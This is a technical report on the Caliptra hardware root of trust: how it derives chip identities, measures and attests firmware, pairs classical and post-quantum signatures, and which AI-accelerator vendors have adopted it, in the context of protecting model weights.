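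The chip normally sends the factory a certificate request containing its IDevID public key, and the manufacturer's certificate authority returns a certificate. The chip signs the request with the matching private key, but this shows only that the sender has that key. An attacker between the chip and the certificate authority could submit a request for a key on their own computer and receive a genuine manufacturer's certificate without needing a secret from any real IDevID.

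To prevent forged certificate requests, the Caliptra 2.0 ROM attaches an HMAC of the request, computed with a secret that the manufacturer placed in the chip. Someone who only intercepts the factory's traffic can't compute this HMAC. The protection works only if the certificate authority checks the HMAC. If the manufacturer puts the same secret in every chip, an attacker who extracts it from one can still forge requests.

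Compromised factory equipment could also write the same secret into two chips. If the chips share a decryption key, they will have the same UDS and IDevID, and the attacker could keep one while the other goes to a data centre. The attacker's chip is less useful than a copied UDS, because it is genuine and still measures its own firmware correctly. But it can answer in place of the other chip, and the attacker can spend months trying to extract the UDS that both chips share. Giving each chip its own decryption key prevents the duplication, since identical fuse contents would decrypt to different secrets. A careful certificate authority could also notice the duplication, because the specification derives each certificate's serial number from the public key, so the two certificates would have the same number.

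### Field entropy and the first enrolment

A chip's owner can't replace the UDS, but can add a secret that did not exist when the chip left the factory. Caliptra has two 16-byte slots of one-time fuses for this field entropy. When a new chip arrives, the owner tells it to fill a slot. The specification recommends mixing a value from the owner with random output from the chip, so that neither alone determines the result. After the next reset, the chip has a new LDevID, which the owner registers and requires from then on. A thief who copied the UDS in the factory can still derive the IDevID but not the new LDevID.

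Registering the right key is difficult. The IDevID signs the LDevID's certificate, which normally shows that the key came from the chip, but not if a thief already has the UDS, which is the case field entropy is meant for. That thief can use the IDevID private key to sign a certificate for a false LDevID. If the thief can also intercept the owner's network traffic during enrolment, the owner will register the false key and later reject the real chip.

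So the owner needs evidence that someone with a stolen UDS couldn't produce. For example, a technician could connect directly to the chip in a room with no outside network. The CHIPS Alliance recommends programming the fuses in a "clean room environment" and says that enrolment must withstand remote interception by someone with the UDS. After registering an LDevID, the owner should not accept a different one certified by the IDevID unless the chip goes through enrolment again.

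A draft from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre hardware designs, improves the request a device sends when an owner wants to certify one of the device's keys. In the existing protocol, only the new key signs the request, so nothing ties the request to a particular device. The draft adds a nonce and a signature from another of the device's keys. This addition is useful if the owner already trusts that other key, but at a first enrolment, a thief with the UDS may also be able to derive it.

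Field entropy also protects only verifiers that check for the registered LDevID. In the serving-node example, the company rents its GPUs, so the data-centre operator would enrol them. If the company's verifier accepts any chain that leads to the manufacturer's root, a thief with a stolen UDS can still pass verification by signing a new LDevID with the stolen IDevID. To prevent this, the company would need the operator's list of registered keys and would have to trust that the operator had enrolled the chips properly.

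Field entropy is less useful to buyers of second-hand chips, because the first owner may have used both slots and fuses can't be cleared for reuse. If so, the chip's identity still works, but the buyer can't add a secret unknown to previous handlers. A buyer who finds an empty slot can fill it and enrol the chip, with independent evidence that the new key is genuine. The CHIPS Alliance says field entropy does not protect against someone who reads the fuses after the owner has programmed them, for instance while the chip is away for repair.

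### Compared with a fixed attestation key

The usual alternative is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component found in many PCs and servers. As Chiang explains, it contains secret seeds that persist through reboots. It uses one of them to generate an endorsement key, which identifies the TPM. In the classic arrangement, the TPM keeps the computer's measurements in registers and signs their values with an attestation key that does not depend on the firmware.

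Verification can be simpler with measurement registers than with DICE. In the easiest cases, a verifier checks the attestation key and then looks for one known register value, which is the same on every machine with the same firmware. The Trusted Computing Group points out that with DICE, two identical machines produce different results because each chip's secret enters the calculation, so the verifier has to examine the whole chain of certificates.

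DICE makes attestation keys easier to renew, because a firmware update gives the chip a new alias key and the chip issues the certificate itself, without involving the manufacturer. A device with a single fixed attestation key can't replace that key if it leaks. A TPM can create new attestation keys, but someone has to certify them, and the endorsement key still comes from the same seed. Caliptra also limits renewal higher up the chain, where the owner can renew the LDevID at most twice and nobody can renew the IDevID.

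If a device's identity is a fixed key, a verifier can revoke trust only in the device as a whole. With DICE, a verifier can reject one firmware version on every chip, or one chip regardless of its firmware. Rejecting a single chip takes some work in Caliptra. The CHIPS Alliance recommends that manufacturers run an online service to check whether IDevID certificates are still valid, but no equivalent exists for LDevID certificates, which expire in the year 9999. Owners therefore have to keep a list of the LDevIDs they accept or revoke a certificate further up the chain.

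An owner or tenant can also issue its own certificate for one of the lower keys. The Open Compute Project describes a tenant whose certificate covers a key derived from the FMC and the owner's settings. If either changes, the chip can no longer produce that key and the certificate stops working. The certificate hasn't been revoked, however, so reinstalling the vulnerable FMC and the old settings after a security fix would bring back the key and make the certificate work again. The tenant therefore also needs a revocation list.

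TPMs have done more to protect privacy. If a device shows every verifier the same key, the verifiers can compare records and track it. The open-source project tpm2-software (2020) describes using a separate attestation key for each verifier, so a verifier can recognise a returning client without learning the TPM's underlying identity. A certificate authority still has to confirm that each key belongs to a real TPM, and it could link the keys. TPM version 1.2 introduced a protocol called Direct Anonymous Attestation to solve this problem, according to FIDIS, a European research network on digital identity.

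Caliptra's certificates provide no comparable anonymity. The LDevID and alias certificates all contain the chip's serial number, so a firmware update changes the keys but doesn't hide which chip it is. This is mostly an advantage for a serving node, because the operator wants to know which machine is requesting the weights. But a tenant could use the serial number to recognise a chip it had rented before.

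## How Caliptra boots and measures a chip

Caliptra is a block of circuitry that a chip maker builds into a larger chip, here an AI accelerator. The CHIPS Alliance expects the block to take up less than one square millimetre. Its name is Spanish for "root cap", the tip of a plant's root.

### A small computer inside the accelerator

The CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Hardware Specification* specifies a 32-bit processor core, 96 KiB of boot ROM and two 256 KiB memories, one for instructions and one for data. The core, a VeeR EL2 that uses the open RISC-V instruction set, runs only Caliptra's code. The ROM locks the instruction memory before the first mutable code (FMC) starts, and the hardware unlocks it only while resetting the core for a firmware update.

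Engines for hashing, encryption, signatures and random numbers surround the core and take secret keys from the key vault. The ROM first tests the cryptographic engines on inputs with known answers, and a wrong answer stops the boot.

The rest of the accelerator communicates with Caliptra through a shared buffer called the mailbox. To send a command, a component acquires the mailbox's lock, writes the command and its data, and sets an "execute" bit. Caliptra then reads the command and writes back a status and any reply. Every access identifies the component that made it, so the hardware can ignore writes from any component that doesn't hold the lock.

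Caliptra's developers wrote its ROM and firmware in Rust, a language whose compiler rejects most code that could read or write the wrong part of memory. The CHIPS Alliance lists memory safety among Caliptra's design principles. Rust does not prevent logic errors, such as checking a signature against the wrong key.

Caliptra's scope is deliberately narrow. The core block gives the chip an identity, checks Caliptra's own firmware, stores measurements and signs reports about them. It does not encrypt the accelerator's data traffic, and it leaves updates and recovery to other parts. The CHIPS Alliance argues that a narrow design is easier to reuse across products and to publish as open source, and it wants chip makers to adopt the code unmodified. However, version 2.0 expanded the scope with a larger subsystem that can control the whole chip's start-up, and version 2.1 added support for managing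 the encryption keys of storage drives.

### Passive mode

In passive mode, Caliptra records the measurements that the accelerator sends but does not load the accelerator's firmware. The CHIPS Alliance describes a start-up that goes roughly as follows:

1. At power-on, the hardware starts both the accelerator's own boot ROM and Caliptra. The accelerator copies fuse values into Caliptra's registers, and Caliptra's ROM begins to run.
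2. Caliptra's ROM derives the chip's identity keys and signals that it is ready. The accelerator's ROM waits for this signal before it fetches any firmware.
3. The accelerator's ROM fetches the first firmware image. If this is Caliptra's own firmware, the accelerator's ROM puts it in the mailbox, and Caliptra's ROM checks its signatures, measures it and starts it.
4. If the image belongs to the accelerator, the accelerator's ROM hashes it, deposits the hash with Caliptra and only then runs the image.
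5. Every later stage does the same for the next one: it fetches the image, checks it, deposits its hash and runs it. Whichever stage reaches Caliptra's firmware hands it to Caliptra's ROM, as in step 3.
6. Caliptra's firmware, once it is running, accepts further deposits and signs attestation reports that include them.

Caliptra extends one of its registers with each deposited measurement, and the ROM locks that register so that later code can't clear it. Malicious firmware that starts in step 5 therefore can't remove its own measurement. It can't read Caliptra's private keys either, since it runs on a different processor.

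If a deposit fails, Caliptra can signal a fatal error over a dedicated wire. The chip maker has to connect this wire to the accelerator's error handling so that the boot stops. Otherwise, the accelerator could continue with a stage missing from the record.

### Why the accelerator's ROM must be trusted too

Premise 3 requires the node to measure all relevant code and settings before they take effect. In passive mode, Caliptra can't ensure this alone because it receives only hashes, not the accelerator's firmware. The accelerator's ROM calculates the first of those hashes.

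Suppose a bug makes this ROM read the first firmware image from flash memory twice, once to hash it and again to run it. An attacker who controls the flash could supply the official image for the first read and a malicious one for the second. The accelerator would deposit the hash of the official image, and Caliptra would sign a report containing that hash. The verifier would find a genuine chip, a valid signature and a known measurement, so the key service would release the key to the malicious firmware.

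As with Caliptra's own ROM, no earlier stage checks this code, so the verifier has to rely on the chip maker's assurance that it is sound. Anyone can read Caliptra's ROM code, but the chip maker doesn't have to publish the accelerator's. The CHIPS Alliance treats Caliptra and the accelerator's security controller as peers with different security responsibilities, and an attestation report in passive mode depends on both.

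In step 1, the accelerator also gives Caliptra the hash of the vendor's signing keys and the minimum security version number. A faulty accelerator ROM could supply the wrong values. For chips that need certification under FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the CHIPS Alliance requires fixed circuitry to copy the device secret, the field entropy and the vendor key hash, so the accelerator's ROM doesn't handle them. On other chips, a verifier that closely checks the FMC alias certificate can still notice a wrong value, because the certificate covers both the vendor key hash and the version number.

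### The limit of eight early measurements

Until Caliptra's firmware is running, the ROM stores the measurements the accelerator sends, and it has room for eight. A ninth makes the ROM raise a fatal error, according to the CHIPS Alliance. The error clears the key vault, and the ROM derives the keys in it only on a cold reset, so the chip cannot attest until then.

Ignoring the ninth measurement would be much worse. Suppose the ninth item is a small program that changes which processors can read the accelerator's memory. A report based on the first eight measurements would contain only good entries, and the log would match the register, so the verifier would have no sign that anything else had run. Restarting Caliptra alone wouldn't solve this, because the changed memory settings could still be in effect. A cold reset restarts the whole chip from its ROMs.

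The fatal error occurs only if the accelerator sends a ninth measurement. If it loads nine items but sends measurements for only eight, Caliptra can't detect the omission. The CHIPS Alliance therefore requires the chip as a whole to disable attestation when it exceeds the limit, and a verifier has to trust that the chip maker has implemented this. Chip makers can avoid the problem by loading Caliptra's firmware early, because the ROM's limit no longer applies once that firmware is running.

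### Subsystem mode

Subsystem mode gives Caliptra control over which firmware the accelerator may run. It adds a second small processor, the Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU), which runs firmware specific to the chip. It also adds a fuse controller and an interface through which another component can stream firmware into the chip, so the accelerator doesn't need its own flash memory for these images. The sender is typically the server's baseboard management controller (BMC). In outline, the CHIPS Alliance describes this sequence:

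1. The MCU's ROM prepares the fuse controller and releases Caliptra from reset. Caliptra's hardware reads the secret fuses itself, and the MCU's ROM copies the remaining values.
2. The BMC streams Caliptra's firmware in blocks of 256 bytes. After the last block arrives and the BMC sends an activation command, Caliptra's ROM checks the signatures, measures the firmware and starts it.
3. The BMC streams a signed manifest containing the hashes of the accelerator's other firmware. Caliptra's firmware checks and measures this manifest.
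4. The BMC streams the MCU's firmware. Caliptra writes it into the MCU's memory, hashes it there and compares the result with the manifest. The MCU cannot access that part of its memory until Caliptra approves the image and sets a "go" bit.
5. The MCU fetches the firmware for the accelerator's other processors and sends each image through Caliptra's hashing engine. If the hash matches the manifest, Caliptra sets a go bit for that image too.

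The BMC was an attractive target in the serving-node example because it can replace a server's firmware remotely. An intruder on the BMC can send any image, but Caliptra rejects images without the right signatures or hashes. The intruder could still stop the accelerator from booting. Caliptra accepts an old manifest only if its security version number is at least the minimum set by the manifest's own counter in the fuses.

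Step 4 gives stronger protection than step 5. In step 4, Caliptra hashes the copy that the MCU will run, in memory that the MCU can't yet access. In step 5, the MCU sends the image to Caliptra and writes it to its destination, so the protection depends on the MCU's firmware writing the same bytes it sent. But Caliptra has already checked that firmware against the manifest and measured the manifest, so a verifier can decide whether to trust the firmware. In passive mode, the accelerator's ROM makes the first measurements, and a verifier has no comparable evidence about that ROM.

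Subsystem mode still requires trust in unmeasured code. The MCU's ROM runs before Caliptra and must deposit measurements of any sensitive code or settings it loads early, including patches stored in fuses. The same limit of eight measurements applies. The CHIPS Alliance provides a reference version of this ROM, also written in Rust, to show chip makers how to connect the MCU with Caliptra.

The wiring also matters, because a go bit protects the accelerator only if its processors cannot run an image without it. Caliptra provides a signal that circuitry can use to block execution, but outside the subsystem, the CHIPS Alliance can only recommend how to use it. Premise 3 therefore still depends partly on the accelerator's design, although it depends less on code that only the chip maker has seen.

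Some accelerators consist of several pieces of silicon, or chiplets, in one package. The main chiplet can boot first and stream firmware over the link between them to the others, which go through the same sequence. A chip maker may instead have one security controller serve every chiplet. A verifier needs to know which arrangement an accelerator uses, because a report from one chiplet may not cover the firmware on the rest.

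### Updates and partial restarts

Subsystem mode also supports updates while the accelerator is running. To update its own firmware, the MCU puts the new image in staging memory, where Caliptra hashes it and compares the hash with the manifest. After an activation command, the hardware resets the MCU, and Caliptra copies the image into the MCU's memory and sets the go bit.

At start-up, Caliptra hashes the MCU's firmware in its final location. During an update, it hashes the staged copy before the transfer, and the CHIPS Alliance lists no second hash afterward. If an attacker could write to the staging memory between the check and the transfer, the MCU might run code that Caliptra never approved, so the chip maker needs to protect that memory. The CHIPS Alliance advises putting the memory's address in the signed manifest, which fixes where Caliptra looks for the image but does not stop anyone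 from writing there.

Parts of an accelerator can also restart separately. Caliptra keeps a restart counter for each part and extends a cumulative measurement each time the part restarts or changes firmware. Suppose a part starts with firmware A, restarts once, switches to firmware B and then restarts twice. The counter reaches 4, and the cumulative measurement covers A, A, B, B, B. The log needs only two entries, one for A at count 0 and one for B at count 2, because the verifier can work out the repeats from the counter.

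These records are relevant to premise 6, that the node stays in the reported state, because they let a new report show changes since start-up. But a key service that requests a report only once, before releasing the key, won't detect later changes.

### Signatures from the vendor and the owner

Caliptra runs firmware only if both the vendor and the chip's owner have signed it. The CHIPS Alliance gives the two signatures equal weight. Requiring the owner's signature lets the owner reject a release and stops a thief who has only the vendor's key from installing firmware on the owner's chips.

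The vendor first signs the header up to the end of the vendor's own section. The owner then signs all of that plus the owner's section, which follows it. The owner can therefore add information without invalidating the vendor's signature. For example, the owner can override the vendor's validity dates for the alias certificates.

The firmware image contains the owner's public key. The ROM reads that key at a cold boot and saves its hash until the next cold boot. An update without a restart must use the same owner and vendor keys, so it can't change who controls the chip. The owner can still prepare for key changes, since the hash can cover a list of keys.

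Caliptra accepts any owner key unless the accelerator supplies an owner hash. The accelerator can supply the hash from its fuses or have its ROM send it in a mailbox command at start-up. The mailbox command leaves the fuses unchanged but relies on the ROM to send the right hash. In either case, a verifier should check the owner hash in the FMC alias certificate.

On a rented serving node, the owner is usually the data-centre operator, not the company whose weights are on the machine. The owner's signature therefore doesn't protect the company against the operator, but the vendor's signature does, because the operator needs it to run its own Caliptra firmware.

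### Signing for other parts of the chip

A verifier normally requests measurements through a standard protocol, the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM). A program on the accelerator called the SPDM responder answers these requests. It runs on the MCU in subsystem mode and on one of the accelerator's other processors in passive mode. If the responder held its own private key, a bug in it could leak the key.

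Caliptra's firmware solves this with the DICE Protection Environment (DPE), a service that holds keys and signs messages for other parts of the chip. It extends the DICE key ladder by one level, deriving a new key, which the CHIPS Alliance calls a leaf key, from the runtime firmware's secret and the measurements in its records. It then issues a certificate for the leaf key that includes the measurements, and signs the certificate with the runtime alias key.

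For example, a verifier sends a nonce to the responder, which passes it to Caliptra. Caliptra's DPE signs the nonce with the leaf key, and the responder returns the signature with the certificates. The verifier checks the chain as before, but continues down to the leaf certificate and its measurements. The DPE allows use of a leaf key only while the measurements in its certificate match the current state, so a valid signature on the nonce shows that the measurements are up to date.

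The DPE signs messages from the responder without checking whether they are true, so an attacker who took over the responder could have it sign a false list of measurements. The verifier should therefore first check the measurement of the responder's firmware in the leaf certificate and believe the message only if that firmware is acceptable. This check would miss an attack that exploited a bug in acceptable firmware while it was running, because the firmware's measurement would be unchanged. The measurements in the certificate are safer because Caliptra's firmware puts them there.

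Other chips can also use these keys to protect stored secrets. A TPM, for instance, can hold a secret and release it only if the server can sign with a particular leaf key. Different firmware would have a different leaf key, so the TPM would not release the secret to it.

Legitimate updates complicate this. The CHIPS Alliance gives the example of a CPU that starts with microcode A, then updates to B and C without restarting. Its leaf key depends on the whole sequence A, B, C. After the next cold boot, the CPU loads C directly, gets a different leaf key and loses access to the secret. To prevent this, the CPU can get the public key it will have after loading C alone from the DPE in advance, then have the TPM protect the secret under that key. This works only if Caliptra's own firmware stays the same, because one version can't calculate another version's keys. If new Caliptra firmware is waiting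 for the next boot, Caliptra has to switch to it before calculating the future key.

### Two kinds of signature

Every signature described so far depends on mathematics that could turn out to be weak. A large enough quantum computer could calculate an elliptic-curve private key from the public key, which anyone can read in a certificate. An attacker could then impersonate an accelerator without opening the chip or stealing anything from the factory. Caliptra's boot ROM can't change after manufacture, so the chip needs protection against this attack from the start.

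Caliptra 2 therefore pairs two signature schemes. ECDSA P-384 uses elliptic curves, and ML-DSA-87 uses lattice problems, which are believed to be hard even for quantum computers. The CHIPS Alliance's *Adam's Bridge ML-KEM Hardware Specification* notes that CNSA 2.0, the US rules for cryptography in national security systems, allows post-quantum schemes only at the highest security level. ML-DSA-87 is the version of ML-DSA at that level. Caliptra 2 keeps ECDSA because industry and government rules still require it, according to the CHIPS Alliance's *Adam's Bridge Hardware Specification*.

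The vendor and the owner each sign the firmware with both ECDSA and ML-DSA, and Caliptra's ROM requires all four signatures to be valid. An attacker who could forge signatures under one scheme would still have to forge them under the other. The CHIPS Alliance uses a similar rule for opening debug access in subsystem mode on a chip already in use. The ROM issues a random 48-byte challenge and opens access only if the reply has valid signatures under both schemes.

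Chip makers can sign firmware with LMS, a hash-based scheme, instead of ML-DSA. Each LMS key can sign only a fixed number of messages, 32,768 with Caliptra's settings. That is plenty for firmware releases, but an accelerator that signs a new nonce for every attestation request could run out of signatures. It would also have to keep a record of which signatures it had used, whereas a DICE chip recreates its keys at every cold boot. Caliptra uses ML-DSA for its post-quantum attestation keys.

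For attestation, the ROM builds two certificate chains, one for ECDSA and one for ML-DSA. Having both adds protection only if the verifier requires valid signatures from each chain, including on the nonce. If it checks only the ECDSA chain, an attacker who breaks ECDSA can send a false chain, and the ML-DSA keys in the real accelerator do not prevent this.

On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. They named no algorithms, so P-384 may or may not be affected. They said the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which include ML-DSA. If P-384 did prove weak, Caliptra 2's firmware checks could still rely on ML-DSA or LMS, but verifiers that accept only ECDSA would need to change.

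### The Adams Bridge accelerator

An ML-DSA-87 signature is 4,627 bytes long, compared with 96 for ECDSA P-384. The ML-DSA-87 private key is too large for a 64-byte slot in the key vault, so Caliptra stores a 32-byte seed and recreates the key from it whenever it needs to sign.

A dedicated circuit called Adams Bridge does these calculations. It handles both ML-DSA and ML-KEM, a post-quantum method for two parties to agree on a secret key. Much of the computing time in both schemes goes to multiplying polynomials, so they can share hardware. The circuit divides the work into stages that run at the same time on different parts of the data.

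The CHIPS Alliance gives the area as 0.1096 square millimetres in a 5-nanometre manufacturing process, with memory taking up about a fifth of it. This area is a noticeable share of a block meant to stay below one square millimetre, but a very small share of a large accelerator.

*Adams Bridge Accelerator* (Bisheh-Niasar, Karabulut and colleagues, 2026) reports that at 600 MHz, Adams Bridge generates an ML-DSA key pair in 26 microseconds, signs in 61 and verifies in 31. Signing time varies because ML-DSA discards some candidate signatures and tries again. Even at equal clock speeds, Adams Bridge would generate a key pair nearly 60 times faster than Caliptra's elliptic-curve engine. At the reported speeds, the four ML-DSA key pairs and three certificates in Caliptra's chain down to the runtime alias key add roughly half a millisecond to a cold boot, so speed is not a good reason to leave them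 out.

Keeping the circuit from leaking its secrets is harder. Someone who measures a chip's power use during a calculation can sometimes work out the key. Adams Bridge splits secret values into random parts, shuffles the order of some operations and takes the same time whatever the secret is. Bisheh-Niasar and colleagues compared up to a million power recordings and found no first-order leakage in the most sensitive parts of the circuit, meaning that no single point in the recordings depended detectably on the secret. This doesn't rule out attacks that combine several points. Karabulut and Azarderakhsh had already described a power-analysis attack on Adams Bridge in *Efficient CPA Attack on Hardware Implementation of ML-DSA*.

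## Who backs Caliptra and which accelerators contain it

AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Caliptra together in October 2022. Companies now sell chips that contain it, but the chips they have identified manage servers and do not run AI models. AMD, Google and Microsoft each publish information about how their AI accelerators or servers check firmware, but none appears to have named an accelerator whose attestation reports Caliptra signs.

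### Why cloud companies wanted one design

Many chips had roots of trust before 2022, but their security properties varied. The Open Compute Project said at Caliptra's launch that the industry had compensated by adding roots of trust to the motherboard. Confidential computing raised the standard because each chip now had to prove its own trustworthiness. Russinovich, writing for Microsoft in *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security*, added that demand was spreading to edge sites, where hardware is more exposed to attack.

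The variety of roots of trust made servers harder for cloud companies to operate. A single server combines a CPU, a BMC, network cards and accelerators, often from different suppliers. In a 2023 talk at Hot Chips, a chip-design conference, the Caliptra team described servers in which some parts have one root of trust, some have another and some have none. The team called this a "massive drain" on operations. The variety also affects tenants, who have to interpret the measurements they receive.

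SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry newsletter, reported soon after the launch that Google and Microsoft had wanted different roots of trust in their suppliers' chips, and that AMD had tried to reconcile the two. It expected both cloud companies to require Caliptra in all processors, networking chips and storage controllers they buy. Neither appears to have published such a requirement. The closest statement is a Google engineer's comment, quoted in *Chip Giants Finalize Specs Baking Security Into Silicon* (Shah, 2024), that Google was working with suppliers to ensure that their chips, including GPUs, contain Caliptra.

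Shah noted that Intel was missing from the project and was promoting its own technology. An Intel speaker was on the programme for an October 2026 panel that covered Caliptra, which suggests some interest but not adoption.

The Open Compute Project publishes the major versions of the Caliptra specification. The CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation project that Caliptra joined in December 2022, hosts the code and the weekly public meeting.

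### Votes, the trademark and outside audits

Anyone can use the code under the Apache 2.0 licence, attend the meetings, or contribute after signing an agreement. But a technical committee of the four founding companies decides major technical issues by a three-quarters vote, according to the CHIPS Alliance. If each company has one vote, any three can overrule the fourth and any two can block a proposal. Google and Microsoft could therefore block a change that the two chip suppliers wanted, and vice versa.

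The committee also decides who may use the Caliptra trademark. The licence lets chip makers change the code, but the trademark gives the founders some influence over a company that wants to sell an altered version as Caliptra. The trademark does not directly help a verifier, because a name on a data sheet is not evidence of what the chip's ROM contains.

Microsoft, Google and the Open Compute Project set up the OCP SAFE programme in 2023 to provide independent reviews. Approved security firms examine a manufacturer's product and issue verifiable endorsements, which a verifier can use alongside the device's own attestation report. Microsoft had previously conducted such reviews internally.

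NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) covers an early example, an assessment of Caliptra 0.9 that Microsoft commissioned in August and September 2023. The CHIPS Alliance now says that Caliptra's hardware code, ROM and firmware have been audited under the programme. Microsoft's *Caliptra 2.1* (2025) adds that outside firms do formal verification, which checks by mathematical proof that a circuit has specified properties. It also says that the project publishes its tests and coverage reports with each release.

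These reviews apply to the shared design. The specification excludes much of what a chip maker does with that design, including physical countermeasures, analogue circuits, factory testing and certification. An accelerator could contain thoroughly audited Caliptra code and still have a flaw in the ROM that sends Caliptra its first measurements.

### Releases from 0.5 to 2.1

The dates below come mainly from the CHIPS Alliance's roadmap and announcements. Most of the features come from its *Caliptra releases*, which gives no date for version 1.2.

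| Version | Date | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | October 2022 | First public specification and initial hardware code |
| 1.0 | February 2024 | Identity, measurement, attestation and the owner's approval of firmware |
| 1.1 | September 2024 | Faster elliptic-curve operations and hardware support for LMS signatures |
| 1.2 | Undated | Checks of the surrounding chip's firmware against a signed manifest |
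| 2.0 | April 2025 | Subsystem mode, ML-DSA signatures and streaming boot |
| 2.1 | October 2025 | ML-KEM and L.O.C.K. storage-key management |

The Open Compute Project published the corresponding specifications slightly later, in March 2024 for version 1.0 and July 2025 for version 2.0.

Caliptra has grown since its design was presented at Hot Chips in 2023. Its boot ROM has tripled from 32 KB to 96 KB, and its two memories have doubled from 128 KB to 256 KB each. Kelly (2025), in *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture*, counts about 1.64 million logic gates in the complete subsystem, nearly a third of them in the Adams Bridge post-quantum circuit. The founders argued for a small design partly because it is easier to audit, and each addition slightly reduces that advantage.

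The Caliptra project numbers the hardware, ROM and firmware separately, so a single version number doesn't fully describe a chip. For example, firmware 1.2 also runs on a chip with 1.0 hardware and a 1.0 ROM, but that chip can never gain the features that need the 1.2 ROM.

The CHIPS Alliance's list also gives every firmware release a security version number of 0, so a verifier can't yet exclude older releases by requiring a minimum number and has to compare hashes instead.

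Microsoft developed L.O.C.K. (Layered Open-source Cryptographic Key-management) with Google and the storage companies Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm, according to the CHIPS Alliance (2025). It manages keys in self-encrypting drives, which encrypt everything written to them. Hardware isolates the keys from other parts of the drive. L.O.C.K. also supports attested erasure, in which the drive makes data unreadable by destroying its encryption key and can provide signed evidence that it destroyed the key. This would be useful when an operator retires a drive that held model weights. L.O.C.K. doesn't protect weights in an accelerator's memory.

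Caliptra 2.1 is the latest version on the CHIPS Alliance's list. Maintenance has continued since then, and OSV's vulnerability database entry *CVE-2026-11835* (2026) lists a firmware patch numbered 2.1.1 and builds dated March 2026. Version 2.2 was in development in summer 2026. In a programme for the October 2026 Open Compute summit, the CHIPS Alliance (2026) described more extensive hardware tests and a USB 2.0 connection for streaming firmware into the chip.

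In the same programme, two Microsoft engineers proposed a way for chips to refresh their certificate chains without needing many more fuses. Engineers from Marvell and Altera proposed making Caliptra the source of encryption keys for other circuits in the chip, which would extend its role well beyond measurement.

### From a supporter's logo to a working accelerator

A company can support Caliptra by contributing code or sitting on its committee without putting it in a chip. A design that a company says will integrate Caliptra may still change or never reach production. Tape-out, when the company sends the finished design to the factory, fixes which circuits are in the chip, but the chip may never go on sale or may use something else for attestation. The key service in the serving-node example needs an accelerator that is available and whose reports Caliptra signs.

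A chip can contain Caliptra without using it. The security-chip company Axiado sells two server-control chips, the AX3000 and AX2000, that contain Caliptra 1.0 in passive mode. Another block, the Secure Vault, handles all communication with Caliptra. Axiado has demonstrated attestation using Caliptra's keys, but customers can configure the chip to bypass Caliptra and have the Secure Vault take the measurements instead.

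In October 2024, CHIPS Alliance congratulated AMD, ASPEED and Axiado on integrating Caliptra 1.x into their products (*Caliptra @ OCP Global Summit 2024*). The announcement does not name AMD's product. The hardware site ServeTheHome has shown ASPEED's AST2700, a BMC, on a server module and lists Caliptra among the chip's features. A better-protected BMC would help a serving node but would not make the GPUs' own reports more reliable.

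| Company | Strongest public evidence | Names an AI accelerator with Caliptra? |
|---|---|---|
| Axiado | Sells server-control chips with Caliptra 1.0 | No |
| ASPEED | Working BMC with Caliptra, shown on a server module | No |
| AMD | Recognised for integrating version 1.x into an unnamed product | No |
| Google | Describes Caliptra as part of its security for CPUs, GPUs and TPUs | No specific model |
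| Microsoft | Has committed to using it in its own cloud chips | No |
| NVIDIA | Founded the project with the other three and contributes to it | Not in the project's announcements |
| Marvell, Nuvoton, ScaleFlux and AMI | Belong to the Caliptra community | No |

None of these companies appears to have announced a tape-out separately, although Axiado and ASPEED must have passed that stage. The commitments by AMD, Google and Microsoft come from the Open Compute Project's version of the specification, which calls Caliptra a "committed intercept" for Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and AMD's server products. A committed intercept is a technology that a company plans to include in a future product. The specification refers to AMD as a CPU vendor, so the commitment may not cover its GPUs.

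Progress has been slower than early reports suggested. SemiAnalysis wrote that Google and Microsoft aimed to put Caliptra in their own chips in 2024. By April 2024, Shah was reporting that the first chips would reach the market in 2026. Microsoft claimed "broad adoption" in October 2025 but named no accelerators.

### AMD's Instinct GPUs

AMD's 2025 data sheet for the Instinct MI350X briefly lists secure boot, secure update and recovery, and "Platform-Level DICE Identity & Attestation". The reference to DICE doesn't show that the GPU contains Caliptra, because a company can implement the DICE standard without Caliptra. AMD lists the same features in marketing material for the MI350P, without further explanation.

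The MI455X belongs to the next generation, the MI400 series. AMD's white paper on its architecture describes a root of trust in the chip's silicon, support for SPDM, a protected mode for confidential computing and optional encryption on the links between GPUs. It does not mention Caliptra or explain which firmware the GPU measures, who issues its certificates or where a verifier can get reference values.

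This matters for Helios, AMD's design for a rack of 72 MI455X GPUs. AMD advertises Helios as having a hardware root of trust and ["continuous attestation at every layer"]. The white paper is the most detailed public document behind this claim, but supports only part of it. The rack has 18 CPUs and six switch trays in addition to the GPUs, and each switch tray has its own processor and boot drive. The white paper describes a root of trust in each GPU, but doesn't explain how the switch trays attest their firmware or how a verifier would combine all the reports.

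If "continuous" means that each component produces new reports while running, those reports could address premise 6, that the node stays in the reported state. AMD doesn't explain how often components would produce new reports or what they would cover. AMD also calls Helios a reference design for other manufacturers to build from, so the BMC firmware and other details may differ between racks. A company that wants to send weights to a Helios rack would need the attestation documents for the rack manufacturer's version.

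### Microsoft's Maia

Microsoft designs its own AI accelerators, called Maia. It doesn't appear to have published how Maia checks its firmware, what identity key it has or which measurements it reports. If Microsoft's commitment to use Caliptra in its own cloud chips includes Maia, some version should eventually contain Caliptra, but Microsoft has not publicly confirmed this.

Microsoft has written at length about the rest of its servers, so its silence on Maia is noticeable. Kelly's 2025 presentation on Azure's hardware security covers a key-protection chip, a secure BMC and Caliptra, but doesn't mention Maia. Microsoft's blog post on the same subject describes Azure Boost, a controller that lets only machines with an approved security configuration join Azure. Servers with Maia accelerators may have to pass this check, but the post doesn't specify whether it covers firmware inside an accelerator.

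Older Microsoft servers protect BMC firmware with Cerberus, a security design that Microsoft gave to the Open Compute Project in 2017. dotmagazine's *Silicon-Level Sovereignty* (2026) still describes Microsoft's approach to AI hardware as a combination of Azure Boost and Cerberus, and its summary does not mention Caliptra.

### Google's TPUs

Google has linked Caliptra to AI accelerators most directly. In describing its Titanium hardware security architecture, Google (2024) writes that Caliptra helps build trust in the firmware of chips "such as CPUs, GPUs, and TPUs". TPUs are Google's own AI accelerators. Google's control systems compare Caliptra's signed reports with the intended state before letting a server into production.

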